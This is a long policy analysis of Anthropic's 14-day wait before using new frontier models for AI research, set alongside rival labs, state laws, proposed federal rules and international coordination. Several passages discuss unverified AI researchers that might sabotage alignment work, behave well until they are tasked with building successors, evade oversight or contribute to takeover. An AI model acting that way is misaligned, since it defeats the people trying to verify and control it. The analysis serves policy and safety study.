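During the 14 days, Anthropic will not use any new model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). This rules out using the model to design training methods, write the code for them or run the experiments if the aim is to make its successors more capable.

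The restriction depends on the purpose of the work, so Anthropic may still use the new model for alignment research, finding security flaws and ordinary office work. It may also test the model, and the rule itself does not stop it from selling access. Human researchers can continue their capabilities research, and they can use any older model for it.

The purpose of AI research is hard to police. The training methods that Anthropic's agents looked for in April would help people supervise stronger AI systems, but they would also get more ability out of those systems, so a lab could honestly classify the work as either supervision or capability research. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and several updates might each be too small to count but add up to a large advance.

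Because the rule allows safety research, Anthropic's best model can spend two weeks working on alignment but not on capabilities, which gives alignment a small head start with each generation. However, people are least likely to notice mistakes or sabotage in this kind of research, and a model can start on it the day its training ends, before anyone has verified the model.

Carlsmith would restrict a possibly scheming AI to work that people can check robustly. That rule would keep a new model off some alignment research but allow some capabilities research. Anthropic's line concerns the speed of self-improvement, so a lab could respect it and still defer to AI early on safety.

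### How large the sacrifice was

In a passage that Constantin quotes, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic had been working at twice its old pace and had stopped all research for those six weeks, it would have given up as much progress as it used to make in 12 weeks.

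But it postponed only one stage. Its researchers could keep looking for better methods in December and use them in a training run that started in January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay to sales may be much closer to the full six weeks, since customers buy only finished models. Amodei's description is therefore more accurate about the company's sales than about its research.

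The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland projects that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because the lab keeps using its previous best model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

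Häggström's estimate is larger, but he is still scornful of it. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond anyone's ability to stop it, and that research halts completely during each 14-day wait, which gives a total of 84 days. All of these estimates fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September; Gould and Bostock's 37 days is about a tenth of a year.

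The wait would matter more if AI progress accelerated. Fourteen days is about 15% of the interval between frontier models if a new one arrives every three months, and nearly half if one arrives every month. If each model has to help build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however capable the models become. Ord objected to the most extreme forecasts on the grounds that each round of improvement takes time, and a waiting period guarantees that it does. Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod", the part that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

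Keeping the rule would also put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage at that point, because a rival without one could gain several generations while Anthropic waited. Anthropic has described its rule as an experiment. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, but nothing outside the company prevents it from shortening the wait.

### What a lab can check in two weeks

Fourteen days allows a lot of automated testing. In Anthropic's August experiment, AI agents took 60 hours to find a training method that removed most of the measured misbehaviour from an unfinished model. In two weeks a lab could run all its alignment tests several times, try to provoke bad behaviour, examine the model's internal workings and have other models search the model's transcripts for cheating.

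Human judgment is slower. METR needed much longer than two weeks to assess how fast Anthropic was progressing, and its staff still disagreed at the end. Progress is easier to measure than whether Anthropic's AI researchers are trustworthy. If the new model produced a novel argument about alignment, expert reviewers might need the full two weeks just to learn the argument's methods. A short test also would not reveal a model that behaves well until it gets the job of creating its successor.

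Greenblatt and Stastny suggested, as a rule of thumb, that before relying on an AI for several months, a lab should run a trial a fifth as long. By that standard the 14-day period looks less inadequate, since it would justify 70 days of reliance, close to the three months or so that a model might remain the best available. But a proper trial would have the model do the work it will do later. Anthropic's rule keeps the model off capabilities research during the wait, so the lab would learn how the model behaves in that work only afterwards.

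The larger weakness is that, under the wording Häggström quotes, the restriction lapses after 14 days whatever Anthropic has found. Amodei presents the rule as a first small step towards a speed limit. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work immediately on the next generation. This aim is reasonable, but a speed limit does not oblige anyone to use the extra time to verify the AI.

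Anthropic's restriction on the internal use of one frontier model is a better example of verification. The restriction applied while Anthropic tested the model further and improved its monitoring, so the length of the delay depended to some extent on what the company learned. Anthropic will also extend its pretraining delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, though only Anthropic decides what is satisfactory.

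Some of the time is going to other problems. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. This work protects the weights from thieves. It also leaves a misbehaving AI researcher fewer flaws to exploit, so trusting it by mistake would do less harm. But it doesn't reveal whether the AI deserves trust. That is the job of the alignment and monitoring teams, and the published staff totals don't show how many people joined them.

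### What the rivals did

Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. DeepMind can't have been reacting to the delay, and its statement doesn't show that it had relaxed any checks. But it was publicly presenting self-improvement, the process Anthropic wanted Congress to slow down, as a success. Anthropic might fear that a rival would do the same during a pause.

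OpenAI responded within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew.

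It is less clear what OpenAI gave up. Deutscher understood Altman and Brockman to mean that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its own next flagship model. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, identifies OpenAI's delay as the one in September. If Lotz is right, OpenAI was referring to a pause that had ended two months earlier. Neither Deutscher nor Lotz reports that OpenAI adopted a waiting period.

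Altman had already told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed on 11 September by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, then both welcomed Amodei's September proposal. These are offers to slow down if others do, and a company gives up nothing by making one until somebody arranges for everyone to accept at once.

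### Whether a careful leader pulls the others up

Amodei defends staying at the front with what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a careful company lowers the risk from the whole industry by showing that good practices are workable and giving rivals a reason to copy them. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He denies that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

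Amodei also admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. He also points out that a company can push for better practices from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks it would have less effect, and this weakens the case for refusing a longer delay in order to stay first.

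Anthropic can show that its caution has sometimes put it at a disadvantage. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, defending the strategy in October, said the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. The claim about the rest of the industry, though, would need evidence that rivals follow such examples even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

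The autumn provides little evidence of that. OpenAI's two pauses came before Anthropic's and followed OpenAI's own failures. METR was already investigating OpenAI in August, before Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside it. The two companies did ask for similar rules, as OpenAI's essay of 30 November shows, but a company gives up much less by asking for a rule than by delaying a model. In early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would adopt a waiting period of its own.

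The opposite view is that a leader's delay only lets others catch up. Anthropic takes this seriously, and Johnson understood Amodei to suggest that the company won't stand alone and watch competitors pass it. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a lab has a 60% chance of finishing first, its AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival's has a 70% chance. A delay lowers the lab's chance of finishing first to 55%. If the lab values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the lab's AI is safe by at least about four percentage points. For someone who doesn't care which company wins, about one point is enough.

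The lab therefore bears most of the loss if its rival catches up, unless the rival is much more careless. If the rival's AI had only a 40% chance of being safe, the neutral observer would also want the delay to raise the chance that the lab's AI is safe by nearly four percentage points. In either case, the delay is worthwhile only if it makes the AI safer, and a lab that waits without verifying anything gives up part of its lead with no benefit.

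Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all, because Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Häggström thinks the behaviour of rivals is irrelevant, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. He sides with those who want the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against this proposal, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

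The delays also test Karnofsky's view that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's old one. Both companies stopped something, though no promise required it. Whether Anthropic slowed down significantly depends on the measure, since its next model will arrive at least six weeks late but its research may be delayed by only days.

The clearest sign of race pressure is that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every company and, on the same day, adopted a 14-day wait for Anthropic alone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to balancing safety against investors' demand for models that keep pace, and Anthropic's shares did rise by about 7% that morning. A company might also start with a short wait because it has never tried one. But if Amodei thinks safety requires the longer wait, the difference of 46 to 76 days is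 roughly the extra delay he is unwilling to accept while his rivals keep going.

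## Shared and binding limits: the White House accord, state laws and proposed waiting periods

Amodei has Anthropic wait 14 days on its own but wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. A lab that waits alone may lose its lead, and in the earlier payoff example, a lab verifies its AI researchers only if its lead is secure. If rivals must wait too, they can't use the time to catch up, so the lab has less reason to defer to its AI researchers before verifying them.

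A limit has this effect only if it binds every rival close enough to take the lead, since one exempt competitor would bring the fear back. It must also cover models that a company uses only internally, because those may be doing the research. Outsiders must be able to check that companies comply, and a company must lose more than it gains by breaking the limit.

If inspectors catch a violation with probability *d* and the company then loses *F*, breaking the limit is profitable whenever the gain is larger than *d* × *F*. In the earlier illustration, a three-month delay cost Anthropic $2.7 billion in revenue. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the company would have to lose more than $5.4 billion each time it was caught for compliance to be the better choice. The loss need not be a fine, since a regulator that can block the model can take away most of the gain.

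### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the accord calls for. A company's own controls should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

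The accord covers the leading American labs, and it applies to unreleased models because it covers training. But the four layers don't limit how much research a company hands to AI, or how fast. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor can test whether a company's controls work as intended, but has no shared standard for how strong they should be.

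The White House accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord deliberately light-touch and reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The accord could still improve a company's internal checks. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the people running the controls would make such warnings harder to ignore. The committee would do little to reduce the pressure to race, because directors also worry about falling behind.

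The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a signatory had broken its promise. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so signatories can't count on their closest rivals to do the same.

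### What the state laws reach

State laws do create duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months.

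This is the closest American law comes to requiring companies to think about unverified AI researchers. But each company writes its own framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and did not prevent the withdrawal. Three months is also a long time between reports. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. At twice the old pace, a lab would make six months of ordinary progress in that time.

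New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act resembles California's law and probably applies to internal use in much the same way. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. It is unclear how closely the auditors will look at a company's internal research.

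None of the three laws requires a company to slow down or to verify its AI researchers to a set standard. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws may work better by giving outsiders information, since a company that misreports its risks could face lawsuits and lose customers if the truth came out.

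### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the much stronger rules that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Companies would assess the risks every time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers including loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

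Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares them to bank supervisors, who have examiners on site. Access alone doesn't let others check a company's research, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. A law could help by letting evaluators give regulators information that a company wants to keep from competitors. Amodei proposes that companies share sensitive information in this way.

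The remaining principles concern speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency would also set capability thresholds and stop models from passing them without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

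Thresholds address early deferral more directly than the waiting period does. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. A wait also ends on schedule, whereas a threshold stops a company until it has the required evidence, so verification becomes part of competing rather than a way to fall behind. However, there is no agreed test of whether an AI researcher can be trusted, and the agency would need one before it could apply the threshold sensibly.

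An earlier draft was much weaker. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential proposal in October that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the danger had to be imminent. This test would rarely stop a company from deferring to an AI researcher before verifying it, because nobody can yet show whether an unverified one is dangerous.

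Amodei has since admitted that that draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that its provisions overriding state laws were too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report on a post he published around 7 December. He promised that Anthropic would support all five principles, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

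The table compares the measures on the four conditions.

| Measure | Binds close rivals | Covers internal research | Outsiders can check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | Partly, through controls on training | Independent auditor | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call | No, Google and Meta are missing | No specific limit | Testing "where appropriate" | No legal penalty |
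| California SB 53 | Large American developers | Yes, but only risk assessment | Published framework, reports to the state | Small fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Large American developers | Probably, as in California | Published framework, incident reports | Small fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large American developers | Unclear | Annual audits from 2028 | Untested |
| Amodei's principles | American companies near the frontier | Yes, including training | Evaluators inside the company | Government could block the model |

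Only the last row comes close to meeting all four conditions, and it isn't law.

### Where federal legislation stands

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law of this kind, and Amodei called his principles an early outline. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was also still a proposal when a public archive copied it in July. Stanton reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats would take control of both houses in January 2027. Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive bill.

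Trump could veto a bill regulating AI, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects a veto and thinks a bipartisan bill is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's own plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

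States don't have to wait for the federal government, so their laws are more likely to change first. But as Leicht observes, passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models lasts. Labs may well have to decide how far to trust the next few generations of AI researchers under existing rules.

### Competition law

Companies could agree on limits among themselves, but American competition law makes this risky. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat them as a cartel even if they only wanted time to test the models.

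Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A safety standard that lets each company choose its own pace is easier to defend legally than a shared delay. A government could remove the legal obstacle by imposing the delay itself or by passing an exemption, but a president's encouragement, as with the White House accord, doesn't exempt anyone. Several chief executives have offered to slow down if others do, and the legal obstacle may be one reason those offers have led to nothing.

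OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that each lab individually adopt common limits on capability and promise not to exceed one until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Because each lab would act alone, it could more easily argue that it had made no agreement with its competitors, but it would also have no obligation to them to keep its promise.

### China

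An American law can't bind Chinese labs, so American labs may only stop fearing each other and start fearing China. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would fit within that lead, but a delay of a year or two would erase it if China kept its present pace.

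Chinese labs might also slow down, however. They train models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would leave Chinese labs less to copy or steal. Amodei wants to widen the gap with export controls on chips, a ban on remote use of data centres and better security for model weights. These measures could make a delay safer for the United States, but they might also make China less willing to agree to a delay of its own.

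Lifland doubts any domestic rule can be enough. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries would have to coordinate. If he is right, a domestic limit is useful mainly because it gives them time to negotiate.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

The longer wait Amodei proposes, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, would restrict only capabilities research, so a company could get around it by calling its work safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to avoid it. The definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does, but it would restrict safety work too. They propose a narrower one that errs towards counting too much,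 because wrongly restricting some harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that would not require auditors to judge what research is for. A company might have to spend 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. If it found a better training method using the safety share, it would have to give the method to its rivals, so it would have little reason to look for one there. Outside experts could also check the alignment research done by AI, and might catch mistakes the company had missed.

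They also propose making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. Nine months is at least three times as long as Amodei's wait. It would give customers and outside researchers most of a year to discover how the model misbehaves before it helps build another. It would also delay when a capable model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

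### Choosing what to measure

Regulators also have to decide which models a rule covers, and they have often used training compute because it is easy to count. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had driven most of the recent progress. The California law still applies to Anthropic if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but duties tied to a particular frontier model could miss some of the year's most capable models.

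Better methods also weaken treaties that rely on counting chips, because they reduce the computing needed. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, if each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) points out that the *AI 2040* plan relied on monitoring every cluster big enough to use published algorithms. Smaller clusters may soon be dangerous too. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

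Pachocki wants to measure pretraining loss, which is closer to ability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures even though Pachocki admits, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that they show competitors more clearly where it stands. In the 2013 race model, knowing where rivals stand usually leads teams to take fewer precautions, so measuring progress helps most when it is combined with a limit.

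Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but sees three problems with a limit based on loss. Such a limit doesn't account for what models learn later through reinforcement learning, companies can change the loss figure by adjusting how they train or measure, and a cap could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

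In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the cap, in which a highly capable model gets an infinitely bad score because it never produces the letter Z. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, but not every subtler version. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better methods that the cap stopped them from using. Progress could then jump if a lab broke the rule or someone stole the methods. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

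Capability measures don't show whether people are still checking the AI that does the research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The oversight figure would be the most useful for spotting early deferral to AI, if outside evaluators could verify it.

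### Who gains from limits, and what delay costs

Some critics suspect that Amodei's proposed rules would protect his company. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, asks who would benefit most from them. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would be exempt. But a challenger would have to start paying for audits and licensed tests just as it became a threat to the leaders. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would delay the leader's newest model and let others catch up.

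If AI does speed up medicine, a four-month delay could also mean that many people die who would otherwise have been saved. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. The waiting period would limit this harm by letting doctors and scientists use the new model in their own work. Leicht adds that a modest slowdown may suit people who want fast progress, because a serious accident could lead politicians to shut down labs or take control of them.

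### Promises that take effect when rivals match them

Even without a law, each company could agree to a limit that would take effect only once its close rivals had agreed to the same one. Signing first would then carry little risk. The limit would still have to comply with competition law, and each company would need to know that the others were keeping to it.

The earlier payoff example shows how much it matters to know whether a rival is keeping its promise to wait. Suppose a lab that waits has a 90% chance of keeping its lead if its rival keeps the promise, and a 50% chance if the rival secretly breaks it. Waiting is then worth 0.89 to the lab if the rival is honest and 0.65 if the rival cheats, while deferring now is worth 0.80. The lab will keep its own promise only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 37.5%. Two labs that both intended to wait would break their promises if each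 thought the other's chance of cheating was higher than that.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to reduce that suspicion. Each company would log and classify all the work its computers do and regularly publish the share that goes to capabilities research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, that share would be 64% at a company that set no limit. They estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover.

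Companies would have strong reasons to cheat, by misclassifying work or renting computers elsewhere. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method couldn't withstand this, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They would have companies report the figures first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. Fear of investor lawsuits might then lead companies to report their pace honestly, whatever investors thought of the pace itself.

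### An international agreement or a halt

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research internationally. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends using the existing US dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

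An agreement would also need a rule that both sides could apply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites scientists from several countries who called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. Such a ban would forbid fully automatic self-improvement, but a lab could comply and still defer to its AI researchers if a person approved each step without understanding it.

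Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China would not slow down no matter what, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Häggström wants the labs to stop outright. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 is not enough because the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

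Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely. Leicht objects that a country that halted might have to resume later from a worse position. Lifland and colleagues treat a mandatory halt as a stopgap until better rules are ready. They argue that the government could enforce one almost immediately, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would be easier to audit than a rule about the purpose of research, but once the halt ended, companies could return their computers to capabilities research and progress would speed up again. The labs' readiness to trust their AI researchers at that point would depend on how much verification they had done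 during the halt, and a rule that committed all their computing power to customers would leave none for verification.
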